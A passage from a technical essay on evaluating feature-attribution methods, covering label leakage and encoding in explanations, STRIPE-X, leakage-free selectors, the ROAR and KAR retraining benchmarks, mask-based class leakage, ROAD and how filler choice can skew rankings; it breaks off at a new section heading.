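Common attribution methods can select evidence in the same one-sided way. LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients each produce a map for one chosen class and give low or negative scores to features that count against it. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, call such methods class-dependent and show that their maps can leak the label.

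One hypothetical example is a hospital note that includes the phrase "denies chest pain". Given the whole note, the patient has a 55% chance of readmission. A map drawn for the class "readmitted" gives "denies" a low score, so the top-ranked words include "chest pain" but not "denies". Based on those words alone, the chance appears to be 80%. If the patient really was readmitted, the shortened note now predicts the outcome better than the full one. For a patient who wasn't readmitted, a map drawn for "not readmitted" would have the opposite bias. A benchmark that draws each map for the true label therefore gives the method some of the answer before testing it.

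The 2023 study tested this on heart recordings, photographs of retinas and hospital discharge notes. Its evaluator was trained on random masks, like EVAL-X, but the study scored predictions by log-likelihood, the average logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. A perfect score is zero, and lower scores are worse. When the maps were drawn for the true label, many of the seven class-dependent methods led the evaluator to a better score with only their top-ranked features than it got with the whole input.

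An imperfect evaluator could also cause this, if it handled short inputs better than complete ones. Jethani and colleagues checked by adapting SHAP to score features on how well they preserve the probabilities of all the classes. In the hospital example, this version would count the move from 55% to 80% as an error. They proved that if the evaluator is perfect, a method without access to the true label can't beat the full input on average. Their adapted methods did beat it slightly in two cases, which indicates roughly how large the evaluator's errors are. The class-dependent methods beat it by more, so leakage probably accounts for most of their advantage.

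Drawing maps for the predicted label removes the average advantage, but an individual map can still make the prediction look more certain than it is. The case for switching methods is less clear. With predicted labels, one of the adapted versions of SHAP came first on the retina photographs. On the heart recordings, the adapted versions scored −0.073 and −0.075, slightly behind the best class-dependent method at −0.069, and on the discharge notes LIME was slightly ahead of them. The researchers also defend class-dependent maps when the question is about one class, such as which parts of a molecule make it likely to stop bacteria from growing.

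### A definition of encoding

Until 2024, researchers mostly identified encoding by example. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a general test. An explanation shows some values, and it also reveals that the method chose to show those features and not others. The explanation encodes if the choice adds information about the label:

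P(label | values shown, and the method chose them) ≠ P(label | values shown)

In a non-encoding explanation, the values shown carry all the information that the explanation gives about the label.

Their main example can be told with three fair coins, a, b and c. If c is heads, the label copies a, and if c is tails, it copies b, with a 10% chance of an error either way. An explanation method uses c to pick out the coin that the label copies, and shows only that coin. Suppose it shows that a is heads. Someone who knows only that a is heads should give a 70% probability to the label "heads", because the label might have copied b. Someone who also knows how the method chooses can infer that c is heads and should say 90%. The explanation therefore encodes, because the choice of coin depends on c but c is not shown, just as troponin was hidden in the hospital explanation.

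Puli and colleagues use this definition to answer the attacks on EVAL-X. They prove that if the evaluator's probabilities are exactly right and the score is log-likelihood, no encoding explanation can reach the best possible score. In the coin example, the best explanation shows both c and the coin that the label copies, and scores about −0.33, while the encoding explanation scores −0.44.

This result is useful, but it doesn't fix the two measures that Hsia and colleagues attacked, eACC and a related ranking measure. Puli and colleagues found that both can miss encoding completely. In the coin example, an evaluator given only "a is heads" predicts "heads" and is right 90% of the time, the highest accuracy possible even with all three coins. The log-likelihood is lower because the evaluator assigns "heads" a probability of only 70%, but accuracy doesn't depend on that probability. The theorem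 also assumes an evaluator without errors, and the attack with copies searches for tokens that produce the desired output, whether or not those tokens are good evidence for it. Puli and colleagues construct a case in which a faulty evaluator gives a perfect score to an explanation made only of noise.

People usually want short explanations, but limiting their length causes another problem. If the method may show only one coin, the best-scoring explanation is the encoding one. Always showing c avoids encoding but scores −0.69, the same as guessing. EVAL-X can therefore rank an encoding explanation above a non-encoding one, even with a perfect evaluator.

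### A stricter score

Puli and colleagues propose a score called STRIPE-X, which subtracts a penalty for encoding:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × I(label; choice of features, given the values shown)

The penalty uses mutual information, and it is zero only if the explanation doesn't encode. In the coin example, knowing that the method chose to show *a* adds about 0.15 bits of information about the label, or 0.10 in the score's natural-logarithm units. With α = 20, the value the researchers used, the encoding explanation's score falls from −0.44 to about −2.5.

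They also tested the score on pictures made of two coloured patches and two photographs of cats or dogs. The colour of the top patch determines whether the label describes the top animal or the bottom one.

| What the explanation shows | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|
| The colour and the relevant animal | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the bottom animal | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| The relevant animal without the colour | −0.41 | −0.87 |
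| The patch that best matches the prediction | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| A coloured patch whose position signals the label | −0.69 | −5.95 |

EVAL-X ranks two encoding explanations above the one that always shows the bottom animal, and STRIPE-X reverses this order. But with a large enough α, STRIPE-X ranks every non-encoding explanation above a given encoding one, even those that highlight features at random. A user might reasonably prefer seeing the relevant animal without the colour to seeing a randomly chosen patch. STRIPE-X detects encoding well, but its ranking doesn't reflect how useful explanations are, and a non-encoding explanation can still be unfaithful to the model.

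Puli and colleagues address part of this by distinguishing explanations of data from explanations of a model. To explain a model, they say, the evaluator should learn to predict the model's outputs instead of the true labels. This would tell apart two classifiers that disagree, but not my two film-review classifiers, which always give the same outputs but rely on different words.

The researchers then tested explanations by Llama 3, a language model from 2024, for encoding. They generated 10,000 short reviews that used one adjective for the writer's day and another for the film. Some ended with "oh wait, reverse the adjectives", so the last sentence determined which adjective described the film. Llama 3 had to judge the sentiment and list the words behind its judgement. In more than 70% of cases it listed the correct adjective but not the last sentence, and its explanations scored −2.78,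 far below the −0.69 expected from guessing.

The finding is clear, but the prompt probably contributed to it. The instructions were to use "as few words as possible" and also to give all the words the model had looked at. A model that follows the first instruction will tend to leave out the sentence that the second requires.

### Preventing the leak

Another approach is to design selectors that can't encode. Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024) derived the exact condition for this in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning Predictions*. The probability of selecting a set of features may depend on the values of those features, but not on the label or the unselected features.

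They show how much a selector can gain by breaking this rule. In their example, the label is the number of heads when two fair coins are tossed. The selector shows the first coin if both are heads, the second coin if exactly one is heads, and nothing if both are tails. Each display corresponds to one label, so the predictor is always right, even though it receives only 0.75 coins on average.

In a larger puzzle with ten yes/no inputs, Oosterhuis and colleagues calculated the best accuracy any selector could achieve without leakage. All four existing systems they tested exceeded this limit, which is only possible with leakage, including REAL-X, the system built to avoid encoding. Puli and colleagues also found that REAL-X encoded the answer. When it could show only one patch of the cat and dog pictures, it always showed the relevant animal and left out the colour.

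Oosterhuis and colleagues built a selector, SUWR, that reveals features step by step. It bases each choice only on the features it has already revealed, and it can't take any of them back. This guarantees that the prediction uses nothing outside the highlighted features. The drawback is that the selector makes its first choice without any information about the input. If it may show only one feature, and all combinations of values are possible, it can't adapt that choice to the input. The restriction didn't hurt accuracy in their image tests, where SUWR did better than REAL-X with the same number of pixels or patches. But SUWR is a classifier with a built-in explanation, so it can't explain an already trained model.

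In *Hide&Seek*, Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) return to joint training and attribute the leakage to the values that replace removed ones. They imagine a café whose profit depends on different drinks on warm and cold days. If the system replaces every removed value with zero, the selector can remove the temperature on all warm days, and the predictor learns to treat a zero as "warm". Temperature then looks unimportant on those days. Their system instead replaces each removed value with a random draw from that feature's normal range, so the predictor can't easily tell which values are real. They report no leakage in their experiments, even when the features were highly correlated.

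Ellinson and colleagues list REAL-X as free of leakage, which contradicts both 2024 papers. The disagreement seems to be about what counts as leakage. REAL-X's predictor never trains on the selector's choices, so the two can't develop a private code, which is the failure Ellinson and colleagues want to prevent. But its selector still reads the whole input and can choose which features to show based on the values of features it hides. Random filler makes a code harder to use in *Hide&Seek*, but the selector there also reads the whole input before choosing, so it isn't guaranteed to meet the condition that Oosterhuis and colleagues derived.

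## The original remove-and-retrain experiment

Remove-and-retrain (ROAR) removes the pixels that an explanation method ranked highest and trains new networks on the resulting images. It repeats this for each method, whereas EVAL-X, which came three years later, trains one evaluator on randomly hidden features and uses it for every explanation. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues presented ROAR at a workshop in 2018, in *Evaluating Feature Importance Estimates*, and NeurIPS published the final version in 2019. ROAR became famous for finding that three popular attribution methods did worse than ranking the pixels at random.

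### The procedure

If a map finds the pixels that carry the evidence, a network that has to learn without those pixels should do badly. The steps are:

1. Train an image classifier on the original images.
2. Use the attribution method to rank the pixels of every training image and every test image by their importance to the class the classifier predicts.
3. In each image, replace the top t% of the pixels with the channel mean, which is the average red, green and blue value.
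4. Train five new classifiers from random starting weights on the altered training images, and average their accuracy on the altered test images.

The researchers did this for t = 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. ROAR removes individual pixels, whereas Samek and colleagues had overwritten whole squares.

Lower accuracy is a better score. The experiment compares each method with two baselines, a random ranking of pixels and a Sobel edge filter, which gives high scores to pixels where the brightness changes sharply. Neither baseline uses the classifier, so a method that reflects the classifier should lower accuracy more than both.

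### Why retrain?

Grey pixels affect a network's predictions unless it has learned to ignore them. Hooker and colleagues measured this effect on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs. Their classifier correctly identified 76.68% of unaltered photographs, but its accuracy fell to 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels. New networks trained on photographs with the same proportion of pixels replaced reached 63.53%.

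The damage lowered the original network's accuracy by about 76 percentage points, and retraining recovered 63 of them. Most of the information needed to classify the photographs was still there, but the original network couldn't use it in that form.

The same results show how repetitive photographs are. Neighbouring pixels are usually alike, so a random tenth of them is nearly enough to classify an image. A network retrained with 99% of the pixels removed still reached 45.40% accuracy.

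### The toy test

To check the idea where they knew the right answer, the researchers made artificial data with 16 features, of which only 4 are informative. Each example x and its label y come from these formulas:

x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10

y = 1 if z > 0, and 0 otherwise

The values z, η and ε are random draws from a normal distribution, and a and d are fixed lists of 16 numbers. Only the first four numbers in a are non-zero, so z, which determines the label, affects only the first four features. The noise η affects all 16 features by different amounts, and ε adds a little more noise.

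The experiment used a linear model to compare three feature rankings: the correct one, a random one, and the correct one reversed. The reversed ranking removes the 12 uninformative features first, so a good test should show no loss of accuracy until 75% of the features are gone. The test showed this with retraining, but without it accuracy fell quickly, which made the worst possible ranking look reasonable.

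The formula explains the difference. Take just two features and leave out ε:

x₁ = 0.1z + η

x₅ = η

Feature 5 contains nothing about z, but x₁ − x₅ = 0.1z, which determines the label perfectly. A linear model therefore learns to subtract feature 5 from feature 1. Setting feature 5 to its average of zero leaves the model with 0.1z + η, which has the same sign as z only about 53% of the time. A retrained model can instead cancel the noise using a second informative feature. If x₂ = −0.1z + η, then x₁ − x₂ = 0.2z, which again determines the label perfectly.

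In this example, the original model did rely on feature 5, so a ranking that puts it high isn't entirely wrong about that model. I think the toy test doesn't account for this. ROAR correctly shows that feature 5 carries no information about the label on its own, but that result describes the data rather than the original model.

### Three datasets and 2,700 networks

The main experiment used ImageNet and two smaller datasets, Birdsnap (47,386 training photographs of birds) and Food 101 (75,750 of dishes). Every classifier was a ResNet-50, a standard image network of the time. Hooker and colleagues evaluated 18 ways of ranking pixels at five removal levels on all three datasets. They also ran a second version of the test that keeps the top pixels instead of removing them, which brought the total to 540 altered datasets. They trained five networks on each, for 2,700 training runs.

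Three of the methods were basic: the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, and guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network. Most of the others built on these three. The table gives the retrained networks' accuracy, in percent, after removal of 90% of the pixels, with lower accuracy indicating a better method.

| Ranking | Birdsnap | Food 101 | ImageNet |
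|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 66.65 | 84.54 | 76.68 |
| Random | 38.12 | 68.37 | 63.53 |
| Edge filter | 44.33 | 69.58 | 65.94 |
| Gradient | 56.08 | 78.36 | 66.75 |
| Guided backpropagation | 59.76 | 75.69 | 70.38 |
| Integrated Gradients | 60.30 | 80.87 | 68.20 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 12.40 | 8.34 | 11.09 |
| VarGrad | 9.23 | 15.69 | 10.41 |

(The last two rows apply those methods to the plain gradient.)

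All three basic methods do worse than both the random ranking and the edge filter on every dataset. The 2018 paper states that this holds at every removal level, but its later results table has small exceptions at 10% removal, where guided backpropagation beats random by 0.4 to 1.6 points. The methods fall further behind random as more pixels are removed. On ImageNet, Integrated Gradients is half a point worse than random at 10% and almost five points worse at 90%.

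The 2019 abstract by Hooker and colleagues describes the finding as "not better than a random designation of feature importance". The result is stranger than that wording suggests, because a map with no information would tie with the random baseline. To do 22 points worse than the baseline, as Integrated Gradients does on Birdsnap, a map must contain considerable information and still leave the useful pixels in the picture.

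Ordinary SmoothGrad did even worse, although averaging 15 noisy gradient maps takes 15 times as much computation as producing one. On Birdsnap, networks retrained without the 90% of pixels it ranked highest still reached 65.02% accuracy, less than two points below the accuracy with whole photographs.

### SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad

The two winners start from the same 15 noisy copies of the image and differ from SmoothGrad only in how they combine the maps. If M is the map for one noisy copy, then for each pixel:

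SmoothGrad = average of M

SmoothGrad-Squared = average of M²

VarGrad = average of (M − SmoothGrad)²

VarGrad is thus the variance, which measures how much a pixel's importance varies with the noise. Suppose that over four noisy copies one pixel gets the values 3, −3, 3 and −3, and another gets 1 every time. SmoothGrad gives the first pixel 0 and the second 1. SmoothGrad-Squared gives them 9 and 1, and VarGrad gives them 9 and 0. The first pixel therefore ranks below the second under SmoothGrad but above it under the other two methods.

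Multiplying out the last formula gives

VarGrad = SmoothGrad-Squared − (SmoothGrad)²

so the two winners rank pixels almost identically whenever the plain average is close to zero. Hooker and colleagues suggest this as the reason for their similar scores.

Nobody designed either method to score well on ROAR. VarGrad came from separate work in 2018, and SmoothGrad-Squared had never appeared in a paper but was the default in SmoothGrad's public code. Many people who thought they were using SmoothGrad may therefore have been using the squared version, which is at the opposite end of ROAR's ranking.

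To test whether squaring alone explained the improvement, the researchers also squared single maps without averaging. The gain was small. All three basic methods moved from slightly below the random ranking to slightly above it, and the largest improvement they mention is 8.43 points, for guided backpropagation at 90% removal. Squaring makes the ranking depend on the size of a value and not its sign. Simonyan and colleagues' original gradient map also ignored sign, because it used absolute values, so the "gradient" method that did worse than random in this experiment was not quite the published one.

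The large gain came from squaring before averaging, and Hooker and colleagues did not settle why. Part of the reason may be that ROAR gives blurry maps better scores, as Song and colleagues later found. The choice of basic method made less difference, and the best one varied by dataset. The two winning methods worked best on the plain gradient for ImageNet and Food 101, and on guided backpropagation for Birdsnap, where both brought accuracy down to 5.2%.

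### Keeping the top pixels instead

The second version of the test, keep and retrain (KAR), keeps the top t% of the pixels, replaces the others with the mean, and retrains. Here, a good explanation should keep accuracy high.

Hooker and colleagues judged KAR a weak test because the methods' results were close together. With 10% of ImageNet's pixels kept, nearly all scores fell between 62% and 71%, while ROAR's scores at 90% removal ranged from about 10% to above 70%. They concluded that choosing pixels worth keeping is easier than choosing those whose removal does the most harm.

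This is fair for ImageNet, but on Birdsnap the KAR scores are not close together. They can usefully be compared with ROAR's, because keeping the top 10% and removing the top 90% both leave the network with a tenth of the image. KAR leaves the tenth that the method ranks highest, and ROAR leaves the tenth that it ranks lowest.

| Ranking (Birdsnap) | Highest-ranked tenth left | Lowest-ranked tenth left |
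|---|---|---|
| Random | 37.24 | 38.12 |
| Edge filter | 44.81 | 44.33 |
| Gradient | 57.51 | 56.08 |
| Integrated Gradients | 62.64 | 60.30 |
| SmoothGrad | 64.64 | 65.02 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 55.32 | 12.40 |
| VarGrad | 55.03 | 9.23 |

For SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, the top tenth of pixels is useful and the bottom tenth is nearly useless, as we would hope. For the other methods, the top and bottom tenths are equally useful, and far better than a random tenth. The lowest-ranked pixels are the ones with the most negative values, so either strongly negative pixels are also informative, or the pattern of missing pixels helps the new network recognise the bird. In both cases, the bad ROAR score is weak evidence about whether the highest-ranked pixels mattered.

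The order of the methods also flips. SmoothGrad scores best in this table when features are kept and worst when they are removed, while VarGrad beats only random and the edge filter when features are kept and comes first when they are removed. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reports the same kind of inconsistency in tests on satellite images, where a method can score high on faithfulness when the most relevant pixels are removed first and low when the least relevant are removed first. Cai and colleagues have since revived keep-and-retrain as the better test, because it tests whether a method finds features that influence the model without requiring the method to find every feature that could predict the label.

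### How Hooker and colleagues read the scores

The researchers knew that the retrained networks are not the network being explained, and they defended the test by working through the possible results of removing the top-ranked pixels.

"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" argues that if accuracy falls, the original network very likely found the removed pixels informative, so the explanation was good. The comparison with random removal matters because removing any pixels lowers accuracy somewhat.

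If accuracy doesn't fall, the removed pixels may have been useless to the network, in which case the low score is justified. Useless pixels include those that carry information in a form the network can't use, such as a curved relationship when the model can only fit straight lines.

The other possibility is that the removed pixels were useful but redundant, and the new network found the same information elsewhere in the image. In that case, a correct explanation gets a bad score. The paper addresses this by testing several removal levels, since accuracy should drop once every copy of the information is gone, as it did at the 75% level in the toy test. This helps only if the explanation ranks all the copies highly, which a correct explanation won't do if the original network used just one.

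"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" acknowledges this problem for decision stumps, which use a single feature and ignore the others, even when another would work just as well. An accurate explanation ranks only the used feature as important, so once that feature is removed, the retrained stump can switch to the other. A random ranking can score better because it may happen to remove both features early. For such models, the paper recommends recomputing the importances after each round of retraining. It considers this unnecessary for deep networks, where every input can contribute to the prediction, and the experiment was too large to do it anyway.

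I am not convinced by the exemption. A deep network can use every pixel, but Cai and colleagues point out that training does not guarantee that it will use all the relevant features. The random-removal results also suggest that it may not, since a network that can classify photographs from a tenth of their pixels hardly needs the rest.

As *Unifying VXAI* notes, retraining tests such as ROAR measure how informative a method's chosen features are on average, so they don't assess the explanation of any particular image. A doctor can't use a ROAR score to check whether the map for one scan is right.

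### What the reviewers thought

In its acceptance notice, NeurIPS (2019) wrote that the paper was "discussed extensively and controversially" and that work remained to be done. One reviewer called the idea "simple, original, and clever" but asked what it measures, given that it doesn't test faithfulness to the original model. Another suspected that ROAR might favour coarse maps over fine ones and wanted an experiment to test this. This reviewer was also unhappy that the benchmark could hardly distinguish between most of the methods.

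A third reviewer in the NeurIPS file wrote that the paper evaluates attribution methods with ROAR but doesn't really evaluate ROAR itself. The reviewer still considered the paper a solid contribution, and found the approach reasonable while researchers in the field disagreed about what such a test should do. I think the criticism is the most important comment in the file, because only the toy test had a known answer to compare with, and it used just 16 features and a linear model. For the photographs, the researchers had to assume that lower accuracy meant a better explanation.

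People also drew opposite conclusions from the main result. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) ran ROAR, found that Integrated Gradients did poorly despite its mathematical guarantees, and took this as proof that explanation methods need benchmarks. Cai and colleagues start from the same conflict between theory and scores but blame the benchmark. The ROAR scores alone aren't enough to decide which conclusion is right.

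### Adoption

Researchers adopted ROAR anyway. Song and colleagues list eleven papers from 2019 to 2025 that used it to compare attribution methods, and four that drew on it to develop new metrics. One of those four introduced ERASER, the text benchmark that the wrapper later gamed. In 2025, Cai and colleagues called ROAR the standard protocol for evaluation with retraining.

Most users have had to scale the experiment down. The 2019 pruning paper compared eight methods at five removal levels with three runs each. Because that took 120 training runs, it had to use CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, instead of ImageNet. The experiment also requires an attribution map for every training image, whereas a test without retraining needs maps only for the test images. Cai and colleagues report a version about 100 times faster than full keep-and-retrain. It adjusts only the network's last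 layer, with a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training passes.

Other studies have changed what the test removes. *Evaluation of Interpretability for Deep Learning algorithms in EEG Emotion Recognition* (2021) applied ROAR to brain recordings of autistic and non-autistic participants. It averaged the importance maps over each group for each facial emotion and used the average to decide what to suppress. Such a score can compare methods at the group level, but it does not evaluate the individual explanations that ROAR was designed to test.

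In 2025 and 2026, ROAR still appears mainly as supporting evidence for new methods:

- *A Theory of the Mechanics of Information* (2025) uses it on tables of data to compare two importance measures from the Howso software with SHAP. On a diabetes dataset, removing half the features raised the prediction error by 24.4% when one Howso measure chose them and by 18.0% when the other did.
- *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that its method brings accuracy on CIFAR-10 down to about 30% at half the pixels removed, lower than any competitor.
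- *TIB* (2026) reports ROAR-style similarity scores for explanations of models that match images with captions, and its own method comes first on all three.

The second of these concludes that its method most accurately finds the features essential to "the model's decision-making process". The original paper invited this inference, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The experiment found that new networks did badly without those pixels, and the original network may or may not have relied on them for its decisions.

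Recent papers view ROAR more favorably than I expected from the criticism. Sarpong and Commey rate it among the more defensible tests of faithfulness because it deals with distribution shift, and they consider the computation it requires its main drawback. *F-Fidelity* also credits ROAR with solving the distribution problem, but questions whether networks retrained on explanation-guided data are suitable for evaluating the explanations.

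*AGOP-IxG* (2026) adapts the experiment to two tables of personal data, one on income and one on credit card defaults. It averages each method's importances over everyone in the training set, removes the top 5% to 50% of the columns for everybody, and summarises the retrained models' accuracy as the area under a curve, as one of the NeurIPS reviewers had suggested for ROAR. This too tests only an average ranking. But since everyone loses the same columns, the choice of columns gives the new model no information about any one person. The original ROAR lacks this protection, which may or may not have been deliberate in the adaptation, because the explanation method computes a separate pattern of holes from each photograph, and that pattern can give the new model information about the photograph.

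## How the shape of the removed area reveals the class

Suppose a network has to decide whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A reasonable explanation marks the object, so ROAR blanks out a patch on the left of some images and on the right of others. The object is gone from every image, but a newly trained network can work out the answer from the position of the patch. Its accuracy stays high, so ROAR gives the explanation a bad score even though it correctly marked the object.

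Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) give this example in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. They call the problem class information leakage because the mask, the yes/no pattern of removed pixels, reveals the class. L2X and similar trained selectors also encoded the label in their choice of features, but an explanation method that isn't trained still leaks the class if its map follows the object.

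Leakage instead raises the score on keep-and-retrain, where high accuracy counts in the explanation's favour. Rong and colleagues imagine a map that removes pixels from the top down for one class and from the bottom up for the other. A retrained network can tell the classes apart perfectly, so the map gets the best possible score, even though it contains no information about which pixels mattered. Someone could game keep-and-retrain by drawing such a map from the model's predicted labels alone.

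### Splitting the score into three parts

Let C be the class, M the mask, and x′ the image with its holes filled. ROAR's result depends on I(x′; C), the information that the filled image carries about the class. This information limits the retrained network's accuracy but doesn't determine it exactly. For example, with two equally common classes and half a bit of information, the best possible classifier is between 75% and 89% accurate.

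The chain rule for mutual information states that two signals together carry what the first carries plus whatever the second adds. It gives the same total whichever signal comes first:

I(x′, M; C) = I(x′; C) + I(M; C given x′)

I(x′, M; C) = I(M; C) + I(x′; C given M)

Setting the right-hand sides equal and rearranging gives the identity that Rong and colleagues use:

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C given M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C given x′)

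evaluation outcome = feature information + mask information − mitigator

Feature information is what the remaining pixels add about the class for someone who already knows the mask, and the test should measure this. Mask information is what the mask alone reveals about the class. The mitigator is what the mask would add about the class for someone who already has the filled image, and it is large when the filler hides which pixels were removed.

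Filling the removed pixels with a fixed colour doesn't hide them. If a network can find the grey pixels, it can reconstruct the mask from the image. Seeing the mask separately then adds nothing, so the mitigator is zero and all of the mask information counts towards the outcome.

In the left/right example, the class carries one bit of information. If the explanation removes the whole object and leaves a plain background, the mask information is one bit and the feature information is zero. With grey filler, the outcome is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit, and the retrained network can be right every time. If the filler continues the background perfectly, all the images look the same. The mitigator is then one bit, the outcome is 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, and the network can only guess. Changing the filler therefore changes the same explanation's ROAR score from the worst possible to the best.

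### A classifier that sees only masks

To find out how much real masks reveal, Rong and colleagues trained a network on masks alone, without any pixel values. They used CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and eight attribution methods: Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, each by itself or combined with one of SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. With masks from Integrated Gradients combined with SmoothGrad, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with about 85% for a network trained on the full photographs.

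They also trained a small network to predict whether each pixel was original or filled. The network made almost no mistakes when the filler was the average colour, so the mitigator must have been close to zero.

A retrained network might still ignore the mask, however informative it is. Better evidence comes from repeating ROAR with a filler that is harder to see. For the SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients, the retrained networks' accuracy was:

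| Pixels removed | Average colour | Less visible filler |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 74.9% | 69.7% |
| 50% | 75.0% | 67.5% |
| 90% | 65.2% | 60.4% |

The less visible filler is computed from the remaining pixels plus random noise, and it leaves those pixels unchanged. The only evidence it removes is therefore the location of the holes, which suggests that the networks had been using the holes to identify the class. When the average colour was used as filler, accuracy didn't fall at all between 10% and 50% removal.

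Part of the reason may be that objects have recognisable outlines. A map that traces a ship closely leaves a ship-shaped hole, which can still reveal the class, so ROAR can give a method a worse score for tracing the object accurately.

Leakage also explains why the order of removal matters so much. It hurts a method's score when the most important pixels are removed first and helps it when the least important are removed first. With average-colour filling, the SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients ranked worst of the four versions when the most important pixels were removed first and best when the least important were, much as SmoothGrad did in Hooker and colleagues' bird photographs. Across all eight methods, the rankings from the two orders were almost uncorrelated (−0.01).

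### ROAD: filling the holes so they don't show

The less visible filler is called noisy linear imputation. It assumes that each missing pixel is a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

missing pixel = 1/6 × (sum of the 4 direct neighbours) + 1/12 × (sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours) + noise

The weights add up to 1. If the direct neighbours have brightnesses of 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7 and the diagonal ones are all 0.6, the missing pixel gets 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 before the noise is added. When some of the neighbours are missing too, each missing pixel gets its own equation, and a computer solves them together. Without the noise, a network could learn to spot pixels that are exact averages of their neighbours.

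This filler improved the agreement between the two removal orders from −0.01 to 0.61. When the most important pixels were removed first, the SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients moved from last of the four versions to first. The VarGrad version came last in both orders, although it had been one of the two clear winners in the original ROAR experiment.

Because the filled images look more like ordinary photographs, Rong and colleagues also tried skipping the retraining. With average-colour filling, the rankings with and without retraining barely correlated (0.15 and 0.09 for the two orders). With the new filler, the correlations rose to 0.84 and 0.94. They concluded that retraining could be dropped and named the version without it ROAD, for "remove and debias". Scoring one attribution method took 33 seconds with ROAD, compared with 65 minutes with ROAR.

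Skipping the retraining has the further advantage of testing the network people want to explain. But it also changes the purpose of the new filler, which now mainly reduces distribution shift. The original network never trained on images with holes, so it had no chance to learn which holes go with which class, though it might still respond to a ship-shaped grey patch a little as it would to a ship.

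### Two orders can agree and both be wrong

The consistency result is weaker outside CIFAR-10. Rong and colleagues repeated the experiment on Food-101, which has larger photographs, and also tried a third filler, a generative adversarial network (GAN) trained to generate realistic pixels. The table shows the correlation between the two removal orders.

| Filler | CIFAR-10, retrained | CIFAR-10, not retrained | Food-101, retrained | Food-101, not retrained |
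|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average colour | −0.01 | 0.01 | −0.26 | 0.32 |
| Noisy linear | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.26 | −0.03 |
| GAN | 0.32 | −0.07 | 0.32 | −0.44 |

ROAD uses the noisy linear filler without retraining. On Food-101, the rankings from its two removal orders don't agree at all, and filling with the plain average colour does better. Rong and colleagues note that the methods' curves are very close together on this dataset, so small differences can change the ranking. That reasonably explains the disagreement, but it also means ROAD couldn't reliably rank these eight methods on Food-101. The time saving has stronger support, since rankings with and without retraining still had a correlation of 0.81 in both orders.

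If leakage were the main cause of the disagreement, the GAN should have produced the most consistent rankings on CIFAR-10, because it hid the holes better than noisy linear imputation did. Instead, its rankings were less consistent. Rong and colleagues give reasons to distrust this filler, which painted new patterns on a dog and worked badly when most of the image was missing. Those reasons may be right, but they imply that fillers affect the rankings in ways other than by revealing the mask.

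Some disagreement is also legitimate. A method might be good at recognising useless background but poor at ordering the pixels that matter. It should then score well when the least important pixels are removed first and badly when the most important are. Rong and colleagues make this point and say that perfect agreement may not be desirable.

Perfect agreement between the two orders would not prove that the score measures faithfulness either. If both orders favoured smooth maps, they could agree on which methods are best while measuring only smoothness. This could happen with ROAD, since Song and colleagues found that blurring a map can improve its ROAD score. To check validity, researchers need cases where they know the right answer from another source.

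### Should the filler match the explanation?

Integrated Gradients with a black baseline explains why a model's output for an image differs from its output for a black image. One could therefore argue that a fair test should replace the removed pixels with black. If the test instead fills them with a blend of their neighbours, it measures the effect of a different change from the one the map explains.

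This is a good argument about a single explanation, but it doesn't help to compare methods. Picard and colleagues proved that the best-scoring method changes with the filler, even when the model is just a weighted sum of its inputs. If every method gets the filler that matches its assumptions, each can score best on its own test. Black is also a fixed colour, so with retraining the holes are visible again and their shape reveals information about the class.

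The choice of baseline can have a large effect on the score. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, switching the baseline of Integrated Gradients from black to a blurred copy of the image raised the method's score on one removal-based metric from 0.16 to 0.30. It is unclear from this experiment how much of the increase came from a better explanation and how much from a better match with the test.

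Researchers can also easily game a comparison through their choice of filler. In *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) compared three methods on handwritten digits, using a score where lower is better. When they replaced the pixels with uniform noise, the plain gradient came first with 20.23 and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network's layers, came last with 25.19. When they blurred the pixels instead, LRP came first with 19.31 and the gradient scored 22.96. Both fillers are common in published work, so neither would make a reader suspicious. Wickstrøm and colleagues treat this as an attack and describe how to search the accepted settings for the one that most favours a chosen method. They do not accuse anyone of having done this.

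Picard and colleagues also object to fillers that depend on the image, and their objection applies to ROAD. They consider a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A faithful map marks the snow, so the test removes it, and a filler that uses the surroundings puts it back. The classifier remains confident, so the faithful map gets a poor score. Their example uses an AI image generator, but averaging neighbouring pixels would also restore some of the snow if enough of it remained around the holes.

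One proposed filler copies the missing pixels from a picture that depends on the model and not on the image. The picture is chosen to make all the inputs to the network's final layer zero, so it counts as blank for that network. This filler offered a better compromise than ten others between removing information and keeping the images familiar to the network. But the picture is the same every time, so a retrained network could presumably learn to recognise it and again use the shape of the removed area to identify the class. The filler therefore suits tests without retraining. It is hard to see how a filler could be both fully undetectable and fully independent of the image.

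### GOAR: moving images instead of deleting pixels

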